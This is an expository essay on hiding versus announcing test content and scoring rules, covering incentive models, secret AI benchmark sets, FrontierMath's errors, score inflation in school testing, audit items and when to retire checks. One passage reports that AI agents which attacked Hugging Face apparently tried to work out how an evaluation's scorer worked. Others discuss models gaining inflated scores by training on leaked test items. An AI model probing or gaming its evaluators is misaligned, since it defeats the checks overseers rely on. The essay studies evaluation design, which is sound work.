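Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and the fine is $100 for each watched mile on which a driver speeds. If the police hide, speeding has an expected cost of $10 a mile, so a driver who gains $5 a mile from speeding will slow down everywhere. If the police announce their positions, he will slow down only on those 10 miles, so hiding deters him more. But a driver who gains $20 a mile will speed everywhere if the police hide, while announced police can still make him slow down for 10 miles.

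The same reasoning applies to a test that samples $k$ of the $n$ topics in a subject. Let $R$ be the reward for knowing a tested topic and $c$ the cost of learning a topic. A pupil who doesn't know which topics will come up learns all of them if

$$c < \frac{k}{n}R,$$

and otherwise learns none. If the school announces the topics, she learns those $k$ topics as long as $c$ is less than $R$. Lazear concludes that schools should announce the exact requirements to pupils who find learning costly. Secrecy suits pupils who learn easily.

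Most classes contain both kinds of pupil. If 30% of a class learn easily, a secret test of 10 topics out of 100 leads those pupils to learn all 100 and the other 70% to learn nothing. The average is 30 topics per pupil, compared with 10 if the school announces which topics it will test. A school that cares most about its weakest pupils might still reasonably announce them. Alternatively, it could keep them secret and either test more topics or increase the reward, so that secrecy works for more pupils.

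This argument casts some doubt on random air monitoring. A county that now cuts pollution on the known monitoring dates gets a clean reading each time. If the dates were secret, each day's effort would have only a one-in-six chance of affecting a reading, and the county might stop making these short-term cuts. The air would then be slightly dirtier on one day in six, but the readings would be accurate. Random monitoring could still be worthwhile, because the EPA would find out which counties exceeded the limits and could make them reduce pollution permanently.

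### When to hide the scoring rule

People may know everything a test covers without knowing how much weight each part carries. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the case for this kind of uncertainty to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole field if they couldn't predict which part the examiners would choose. They use a model to examine when an employer gains by hiding the weights.

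A worker has two tasks. A unit of effort on one is $\lambda$ times as burdensome to her as a unit on the other, and only she knows which task is harder. Her employer wants both done and can measure both, with some error. If he pays the same rate for each, she works only on the easier one. He could get her to do both by paying more for the harder task, but he doesn't know which that is. If he lets her choose between two contracts, she will be tempted by the one that pays extra for the task she finds easier. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of openly stated linear contracts gets both types of worker to do both tasks.

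The employer can instead announce a lottery. One task will earn a rate of $\beta$ and the other a lower rate of $k\beta$, and the worker must choose her efforts before she learns which is which. Neglecting a task is now a gamble, and a worker who dislikes risk can protect herself by doing some of both. Let $e_1$ be her effort on the easier task and $e_2$ her effort on the harder one. As long as she works on both, her total effort, with harder work counting for more, is

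$$e_1 + \lambda e_2 = \frac{\beta(1+k)}{1+\lambda}.$$

The imbalance between the tasks is

$$e_1 - e_2 = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda}\right),$$

where $r$ measures how much she dislikes risk. With $\lambda = 1.25$ and $r = 4$, her efforts are:

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Effort on the easier task | Effort on the harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (no lottery) | 1.00 | 0 |
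| 1 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

A wider gap between the rates balances her work, but she does less of it because she expects to earn less per unit of effort. The employer can recover some of the lost effort by raising the higher rate, as in the bottom row. Her pay then depends more on the measurement error in a single task, and he has to pay her more to accept that risk.

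Ederer and colleagues show that hiding the weights can benefit the employer only if the worker knows something about her preferences that he doesn't, she dislikes risk enough to protect herself against it, and he cares more about balance than she cares about avoiding the harder task. If any of these conditions fails, he does better with an open scheme. Secrecy works best when the worker only slightly prefers one task, when she strongly dislikes risk and the measurements are precise, or when the errors in the two measurements are very small or nearly identical.

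The comparison covers only simple contracts, in which pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that an employer who could write a contract of any complexity could design an open one that beat the lottery, but they think such a contract would be hard to describe and understand.

The condition about risk limits what random scoring can do in AI training. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever earns the highest average reward, so switching at random between two graders should have roughly the same effect as averaging their scores. A hidden scoring rule could still influence companies that compete on a benchmark, because companies can dislike risk.

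Hiding the weights also can't prevent tricks that are easy enough to be worth doing whatever the weights are. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools, ranked by U.S. News under a published formula, created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures. A school might do this whether employment counted for 10% or 30% of its score. Hiding a scoring rule can even provoke attempts to discover it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation for METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

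### Public, semi-private and private test sets

AI benchmarks rely mostly on hiding the items. They commonly divide them into a public set for practice and one or more hidden sets for the scores that count. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a series of puzzle benchmarks called ARC-AGI, uses three sets. In ARC-AGI-3, a model explores unfamiliar grid worlds without instructions and must work out the rules and the goal. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark has 25 public environments, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. ARC Prize publishes only total scores for the hidden environments, which slows the leakage of information about them. It doesn't accept public scores as a measure of progress, because developers can tune their systems to the public environments.

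The semi-private set exists because most companies won't hand over their best models, so a tester has to send the tasks to the company's servers and collect the model's replies. She doesn't send the answers, but a company that kept the tasks could solve them and train on the solutions. ARC Prize therefore asks companies to agree not to retain data from the tests. An outsider would struggle to verify that a company had kept this promise.

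ARC Prize ranks competition entries on its private set of tasks, which very few people can access. Entrants submit their programs, so the tasks never have to leave the organiser's machines. This protects the tasks much better, but a company would have to submit its model in the same way, which makes the best-protected set little use for testing the leading commercial models.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. It is sensible not to assume that closer scores are good news, but a narrowing gap is ambiguous. Suppose one model scores 80% on the public tasks and 60% on the semi-private ones, and a later model scores 90% on both. The semi-private tasks may have leaked, or the later model may be so capable that having seen the public tasks no longer gives it an advantage. Zhang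 and colleagues offered the second explanation for Mistral Large's equal scores on old and new arithmetic problems. Testing the later model on the private set could settle the question, if the company allowed it.

A publisher of public test questions can add a marker string to every file, a long random sequence of characters that shouldn't appear anywhere else. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. This protects against accidental training on the test, but only if developers run the search, and it fails when someone copies a question into a blog post without the marker. Outsiders can also check for contamination by giving a model the first few characters of the string. If the model completes it, the model has almost certainly trained on a document that contained the string, although that document may have discussed the marker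 without including any test questions.

### FrontierMath and the cost of hidden items

Secrecy also keeps out people who might notice mistakes. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems in FrontierMath, and it reports scores on the rest. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of the flags were probably valid. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reported on 12 June that the update had addressed errors in 42% of problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, which left 338. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, the errors affected 19 of the original 50 problems.

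OpenAI had announced o3's FrontierMath score about 18 months earlier. During that time, readers could not tell how many failures came from faulty problems and how many from the models. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's announcements, says the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore seem to have distorted estimates of the models' mathematical ability more than comparisons between models.

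Publishing the FrontierMath problems might not have prevented the errors, since OpenAI found many broken tasks in the public part of SWE-bench Pro. But OpenAI, which hadn't created that benchmark, could audit those tasks because they were public. With FrontierMath, outsiders depended on Epoch to look for errors and report them. Epoch did both and published the number of corrections, but an organisation with more to lose might not have reported the errors.

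If a model gives the same wrong answer as a secret key, it has probably seen the key, unless the mistake is one that a good mathematician might easily make. Epoch could have checked for this by comparing models' answers with its key before correcting it. The comparison would do little to identify models that had seen the problems without the answers.

### Letting some people look

Test items need to be kept secret only from people who could gain by seeing them. Others can inspect the items under controlled conditions. In a sealed review, outside experts promise not to disclose the items, examine them on the organiser's machines, and publish the number and kinds of faults they find. The experts should solve each problem before seeing the official answer, because people tend to overlook mistakes in a solution they have just read.

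Comparing the findings of two separate teams also gives an estimate of how many faults both have missed. Suppose one team finds 60 faulty problems and the other finds 50, with 40 in common. The second team has found 40 of the first team's 60, or two-thirds. If it has found the same share of all the faults, its 50 are two-thirds of the total, so the total is about 75. The teams have found 70 between them, so about five remain. This estimate will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, because the two teams' mistakes are then not independent.

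Every additional reviewer could leak the problems, and having an AI model review them can expose them just as a test can, since someone has to send them to the model. Reviewers who work for AI companies, or hope to, have a conflict of interest. In specialised fields, it may be hard to find qualified people without one.

An organiser can also publish a random sample of the items. If 42% of the problems are faulty, a random sample of 12 will contain about five faulty ones, and the chance of it containing none is roughly one in 700. Outside mathematicians working through such a sample would probably have discovered that FrontierMath had a serious problem, even if they couldn't say which of the unpublished problems were wrong. The sample has to be random because an organiser who picks the examples will choose ones she has checked carefully. The published problems can no longer serve as hidden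 items, but a public estimate of the error rate is worth losing 12 problems out of 350.

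## Rotating and renewing the check

Hidden items leak slowly, and published ones can end up in the next round of training data, so any check that people care about eventually needs new items. Rotation protects a check only if the organiser replaces items faster than people or models adapt to them. A drop in scores on the new items can also show how inflated the old scores were.

### A district that changed its test

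In 1987 a large, poor, urban American school district replaced the commercial test it had given third-graders through 1986 with another multiple-choice test, and its schools felt pressure to do well on the new one. For *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (1991), Koretz, Linn and colleagues followed the district's scores until 1990 and then gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

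The results are in grade equivalents, which give the school year and month in which a typical American pupil would earn a given score. The district tested in spring, so 3.7 was the national median.

| Median school | Old test, 1986 | New test, 1987 | New test, 1990 | Old test again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

When the test changed, mathematics scores fell by more than half a school year, then recovered, especially in the second year. By 1990 the district's reported results were slightly better than in 1986, but on the old test its pupils were four months behind the pupils of 1986. Teachers had apparently stopped preparing classes for the old test and learned to prepare them for the new one.

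Harder norms probably explain a month or two of the drop in 1987. Publishers set a test's norms by trying it out on a national sample, and the new test's norms were seven years more recent and harder to meet. When Koretz and colleagues converted the old test's 1990 mathematics results to norms about as recent as the new test's, the median fell from 3.83 to 3.7. Harder norms can't explain the four-month decline on the old test, because the questions and norms were the same in both years.

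In 1990, the median school scored six months higher in mathematics on the district's new test than on the old one, using comparable norms. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year higher, and one scored more than three years higher. The largest gaps are exaggerated, however, because the new test's scale stretches high scores.

Reading fits this account less well. Reading scores fell by eight months and regained only one, so teachers showed little sign of adapting to the new test. Performance on the old test still fell by four months. On comparable norms, the median school got almost the same reading result on both tests in 1990.

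Changes in the population don't explain the decline, since the typical school's share of minority pupils stayed almost the same. To find out whether low effort on a test without consequences explained it, the researchers gave 136 pupils a version of the district's mathematics test, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. Their median was 4.8, compared with 4.9 on the official test. Practice from the first sitting may have hidden some loss of effort, but probably not six months' worth.

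The parallel form results also show a weakness of rotation. The mathematics score was one month lower on new questions of the same design, but about seven months lower on a different test for the pupils who took both. If the district had rotated parallel forms every year, it would have detected hardly any of the inflation.

Phelps, who blames score inflation on lax security, objects in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that neither the district nor the tests have been identified. The complaint is fair because nobody can repeat the study. But Koretz and colleagues had to promise confidentiality to get any district to take part, and even so, one district withdrew weeks before testing because it feared exposure. A study of one district can't show how common the pattern is, but similar gaps later appeared on named tests in Kentucky and Texas.

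### Separating inflation from difficulty

A drop on new items mixes inflation with any difference in difficulty. To separate them, the organiser needs a reference group that has prepared for neither set. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old items and 65% on the new ones, while the reference group scores 60% and 58%. If $M$ stands for the model's scores and $R$ for the reference group's, the estimated inflation is

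$$(M_{\text{old}} - M_{\text{new}}) - (R_{\text{old}} - R_{\text{new}}) = 15 - 2 = 13 \text{ points}.$$

This calculation assumes that, without exposure to the old items, the model would have lost the same two points as the reference group. That could be wrong if the new set contains more of a topic this model handles poorly, or if stronger and weaker test-takers lose different amounts. For example, the best image classifiers lost much less accuracy than the simplest ones on the new CIFAR-10 images.

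The reference group must also have had no exposure to the old items, because exposure would raise its score on them and make everyone else's inflation look smaller than it is. If four of its 60 points on the old items came from exposure, its uninflated score was 56%, the new items were two points easier rather than harder, and the model's inflation was 17 points.

With 500 items in each set, and treating the four scores as independent, the 13-point estimate has a sampling margin of error of about 8 points, so it shows that there is inflation but doesn't measure it precisely. It also leaves out any inflation that the two sets share, such as gains from practising this type of question.

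The 1991 study used this method for one of its comparisons. The researchers wrote a new test that covered the same content as the district's test but used other question formats, including open-ended questions. Pupils might do worse on it simply because those formats are harder. Lorrie Shepard, one of the researchers, explains in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology) that they adjusted for this using pupils in Colorado, to whom both tests were equally unfamiliar. After this adjustment, the district's pupils still scored seven months lower in mathematics and three months lower in reading on the new test than on the district's test.

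### Audit items inside the test

A district can't give a whole second test every year, and NAEP covers few grades and no individual schools. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed *self-monitoring assessments*, high-stakes tests that include some audit items that don't follow the test's usual patterns. The same pupils answer both kinds of item on the same day with the same motivation. If they do much worse on the audit items than expected, their scores on the ordinary items are probably inflated.

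Some audit items cover content that the test normally leaves out, and others cover the usual content in an unusual style. For example, if the ordinary questions on Pythagoras's theorem all have whole-number answers, an audit item could have an answer that isn't a whole number and let pupils use a calculator. A pupil who has only memorised the common ratios will get it wrong. Small changes like this can have a large effect. Shepard describes an experiment that trained pupils to convert Roman numerals to Arabic ones, or the reverse. Pupils who then had to convert in the direction they hadn't practised scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

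The timing of audit items involves a trade-off. If a state includes them from the first year, before anyone has had a chance to coach, it learns how hard they are compared with the ordinary items and can track the gap in scores from then on. But nobody knows yet which patterns teachers will exploit. If the state waits two years, it can study old papers and preparation books and target the audit items at those patterns. By then, however, it has no clean baseline, so it can't tell how much of the gap comes from inflation and how much from difficulty. It can only compare the gap across schools.

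Audit items, like any other test items, need replacing once they have been used, because preparation books can then include them. If pupils practise them, the gap will close without any improvement in mathematics. Koretz and Béguin suggest writing several sets, trying all of them in the first year and using a different set each year after that. The sets must also differ in style, or coaching for one will help with the next. Teachers have less incentive to coach pupils for audit items than for ordinary ones, because each kind of audit question rarely appears. A state can reduce that incentive further by giving audit items only to a sample of pupils.

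### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried the idea on New York State's mathematics tests, where scores were already known to be inflated. In the testing programme's first three years, the average eighth-grade score rose nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over the four years spanning that period. State officials had publicly called the results misleading and promised less predictable tests.

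In the first trial, the researchers put six audit items into a separate field test, with small samples of pupils who had little reason to try hard. In the second, they put audit items into the real test, but at most four per form. For the third, they used questions that the state had added for its own reasons when it lengthened its tests. Those questions covered standards the state had never tested before, and the researchers treated them as audit items.

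All three trials came after years of coaching, so the researchers had no uncoached baseline. Instead, they looked for larger gaps where they expected more test preparation. Their most important comparison involved pupils who had scored just below the pass mark the year before. A school gains most by getting these pupils to pass, so teachers have a reason to coach them.

According to *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, the audit items worked as expected in many of the trials. The gap was related to having scored just below the pass mark and to school poverty. There were also several null results. Since the inflation was already well established, these suggest that a handful of audit items can easily miss it, so a state shouldn't take a small gap to mean that its scores aren't inflated.

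Koretz and Béguin describe an even weaker signal from an earlier Kentucky comparison of new questions with ones the state had reused. In three of four comparisons in mathematics, the new questions were somewhat harder, relative to the reused ones, in schools with larger score gains. In reading there was no relationship. The new questions resembled the old ones, so preparation for the old ones probably helped with both.

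Published comments on the proposal include *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010). In another comment, *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*, Briggs (2010) preferred experiments. An experiment could, for example, attach stakes to the test in randomly chosen schools and compare all schools on a second test. That would give much clearer evidence than a gap between scores on two sorts of question, but the state would have to exempt some schools from its accountability rules. Audit items are cheaper and can be used every year, so a state might sensibly run an experiment to find out whether its audit items work.

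Koretz and Béguin also point to a political obstacle. Everyone in the system, from teachers to state officials, wants scores to rise, and audit items can only lower the reported gains or leave them unchanged. They conclude that tests with these items need either a change in policy or an outside body with no interest in higher scores.

### AI benchmarks with an expiry date

Some AI benchmarks try to limit contamination by using recent questions. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from programming contest sites and records their publication dates, so testers can limit scoring to problems published after a model's training data ends. LiveBench, which White, Dooley and colleagues also introduced in 2024, draws many of its questions from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles. Its designers planned to replace the whole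 set about every six months.

The dates also help to show whether a model scores worse on newer problems because it hasn't seen them or because they are harder. Suppose one model's training data ends in January and its scores drop on problems published after January, while a second model's data ends in September and its scores don't drop until then. Harder problems can't explain both patterns, because the two models faced the same problems. Jain and colleagues found a sharp drop of this kind for a DeepSeek programming model on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards, and suspected that the model had trained on earlier ones.

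That result shows that dated problems can expose inflation on old items. It is weaker evidence that scores on new items are free of inflation, because new contest problems reuse many of the techniques and formats of old ones. This is particularly true in 2026, when developers have had two more years to practise on contest problems. LiveBench's designers also became more cautious. The first version of their paper called the benchmark "contamination-free" in its title, and a later version called it "contamination-limited".

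Dated benchmarks also need a steady supply of new problems. If contests produce 40 suitable problems a month, a model can be tested on only 120 three months after its training data ends, and the margin of error on a score near 50% is about 9 points. Waiting longer makes the score more precise, but the model may be out of date by then. Using new problems also doesn't protect the test if the model can search the web while taking it, because it may find published solutions.

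### Broken trends

Writing new test questions costs money, and good ones need checking and trial runs. Koretz and Béguin considered making the entire test unpredictable but judged it impractical because it would require too many questions and make it hard to compare one year's scores with the next.

American states lost many such comparisons when they replaced their tests. reardon and colleagues found that only 34 of 204 combinations of state, subject and grade (16.7%) had comparable scales in 2013 and 2015, when many states were adopting new tests for the Common Core standards. Over all seven periods between 2009 and 2024, the figure was 63.7%. A break in the trend also lets officials blame the new test for a drop in scores, and without a reference group nobody can show how much of the drop was due to inflation in the old scores.

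Test-makers usually preserve a trend by repeating some questions, called *linking items*, from one year to the next. If pupils do better on these, test-makers conclude that pupils have improved. If pupils do equally well on these but worse on the rest of the test, test-makers conclude that the new questions are harder and adjust the scores upwards.

Coaching can cause this adjustment to inflate scores. Suppose pupils answer 60% of the linking items correctly in the first year and 68% in the second, but only two of the eight points reflect better mathematics. The second year's new questions are equally difficult, and pupils answer 62% of them correctly. Because the same pupils did better on the linking items, the test-maker concludes that the new questions are six points harder and adds six points to compensate. The state then reports a gain of eight points, although the unadjusted scores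 on the new questions correctly showed a gain of two.

A test-maker can avoid this by having pupils elsewhere, whose schools don't face that test's stakes, answer both sets. They would find the two equally difficult, so the test-maker would make no adjustment. Using a reference group in this way has practical drawbacks. Other districts have little to gain from taking part, they may teach a different curriculum, and their pupils may not try. In one high-school trial that Koretz and Béguin knew of, most pupils left the hard written questions blank. Even with clean linking items, some error remains because the items are only a small sample of possible questions, and testing more pupils doesn't reduce it.

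### Replacing a few items at a time

An organiser can replace a quarter of the items each round instead of changing them all at once. The trend is easier to follow because three-quarters of the test stays the same, and each round allows a comparison between scores on new and old items. On a 600-item test with scores near 70%, however, the difference between 150 new items and 450 old ones has a margin of error of about 8 points. Pooling four rounds cuts that to about 4 if the difference stays roughly constant. The organiser still needs a reference group, because each new batch may be harder or easier than the last.

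Staggered replacement is safest when people adapt slowly. In the 1991 district, much of the recovery in mathematics came within a year, so replacing a quarter of the questions each year would have left most of the test open to coaching. A model can take in a published answer key in a single training run. Organisers of AI benchmarks should therefore keep current items hidden and treat any leaked item as old, whatever its planned retirement date.

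An organiser can publish items when she retires them. Outsiders can then look for faulty questions and wrong answers, which they couldn't do for FrontierMath's hidden problems, and she can correct the old scores. But retired items also make excellent practice material, as Texas's published exams did for its teachers, so publication works best when the next batch differs in style as well as wording. If she plans to reuse some items for linking, she must keep those unpublished and should ask outside reviewers to check them in confidence.

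These methods complement one another. Linking items preserve the trend, staggered replacement shows when those items have become inflated, a reference group shows how inflated they are, and publishing retired items reveals mistakes that the other three would miss.

### When to retire a check or spend it

An organiser can decide whether to retire a check by considering how score inflation affects the decision the check has to support. Suppose model A scores 80% on the old items and 65% on new ones, model B scores 74% and 70%, and a reference group scores two points lower on the new items. Subtracting those two points from each model's drop leaves A's old score inflated by 13 points and B's by 2. The old items rank the models in the wrong order, so anyone choosing between the models should stop using them. If both scores were inflated by 13 points, the old items could still rank the models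 correctly, but nobody should quote 80% as a measure of what A can do.

This suggests retiring a check once the difference in inflation between candidates is as large as the smallest score difference that would change the decision. If the margin of error on the estimate is too large to tell, evaluators need more new items before they can rely on the old scores for important decisions. When the decision depends on a fixed pass mark, the total inflation matters, and the check should be retired once inflation could raise a failing candidate's score to the pass mark.

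A developer may also want to use up a check on purpose by training on it. Retired items are the natural choice, because they have already lost most of their value as evidence. For a check that still works, three conditions should hold first:

1. A replacement is already running, and both checks have measured the same models for at least one round.
2. The replacement catches known failures that the old check misses. A freshly fitted probe may not qualify if it reads the same model in the same way as the old one.
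3. Nobody will use the old check's later scores as evidence that the training worked.

The second condition is needed because a replacement that makes the same mistakes as the old check can't catch the problems that training on the old one missed. The developer should test whether the two share mistakes before she starts training, while she can still use the old check to find where the new one fails.
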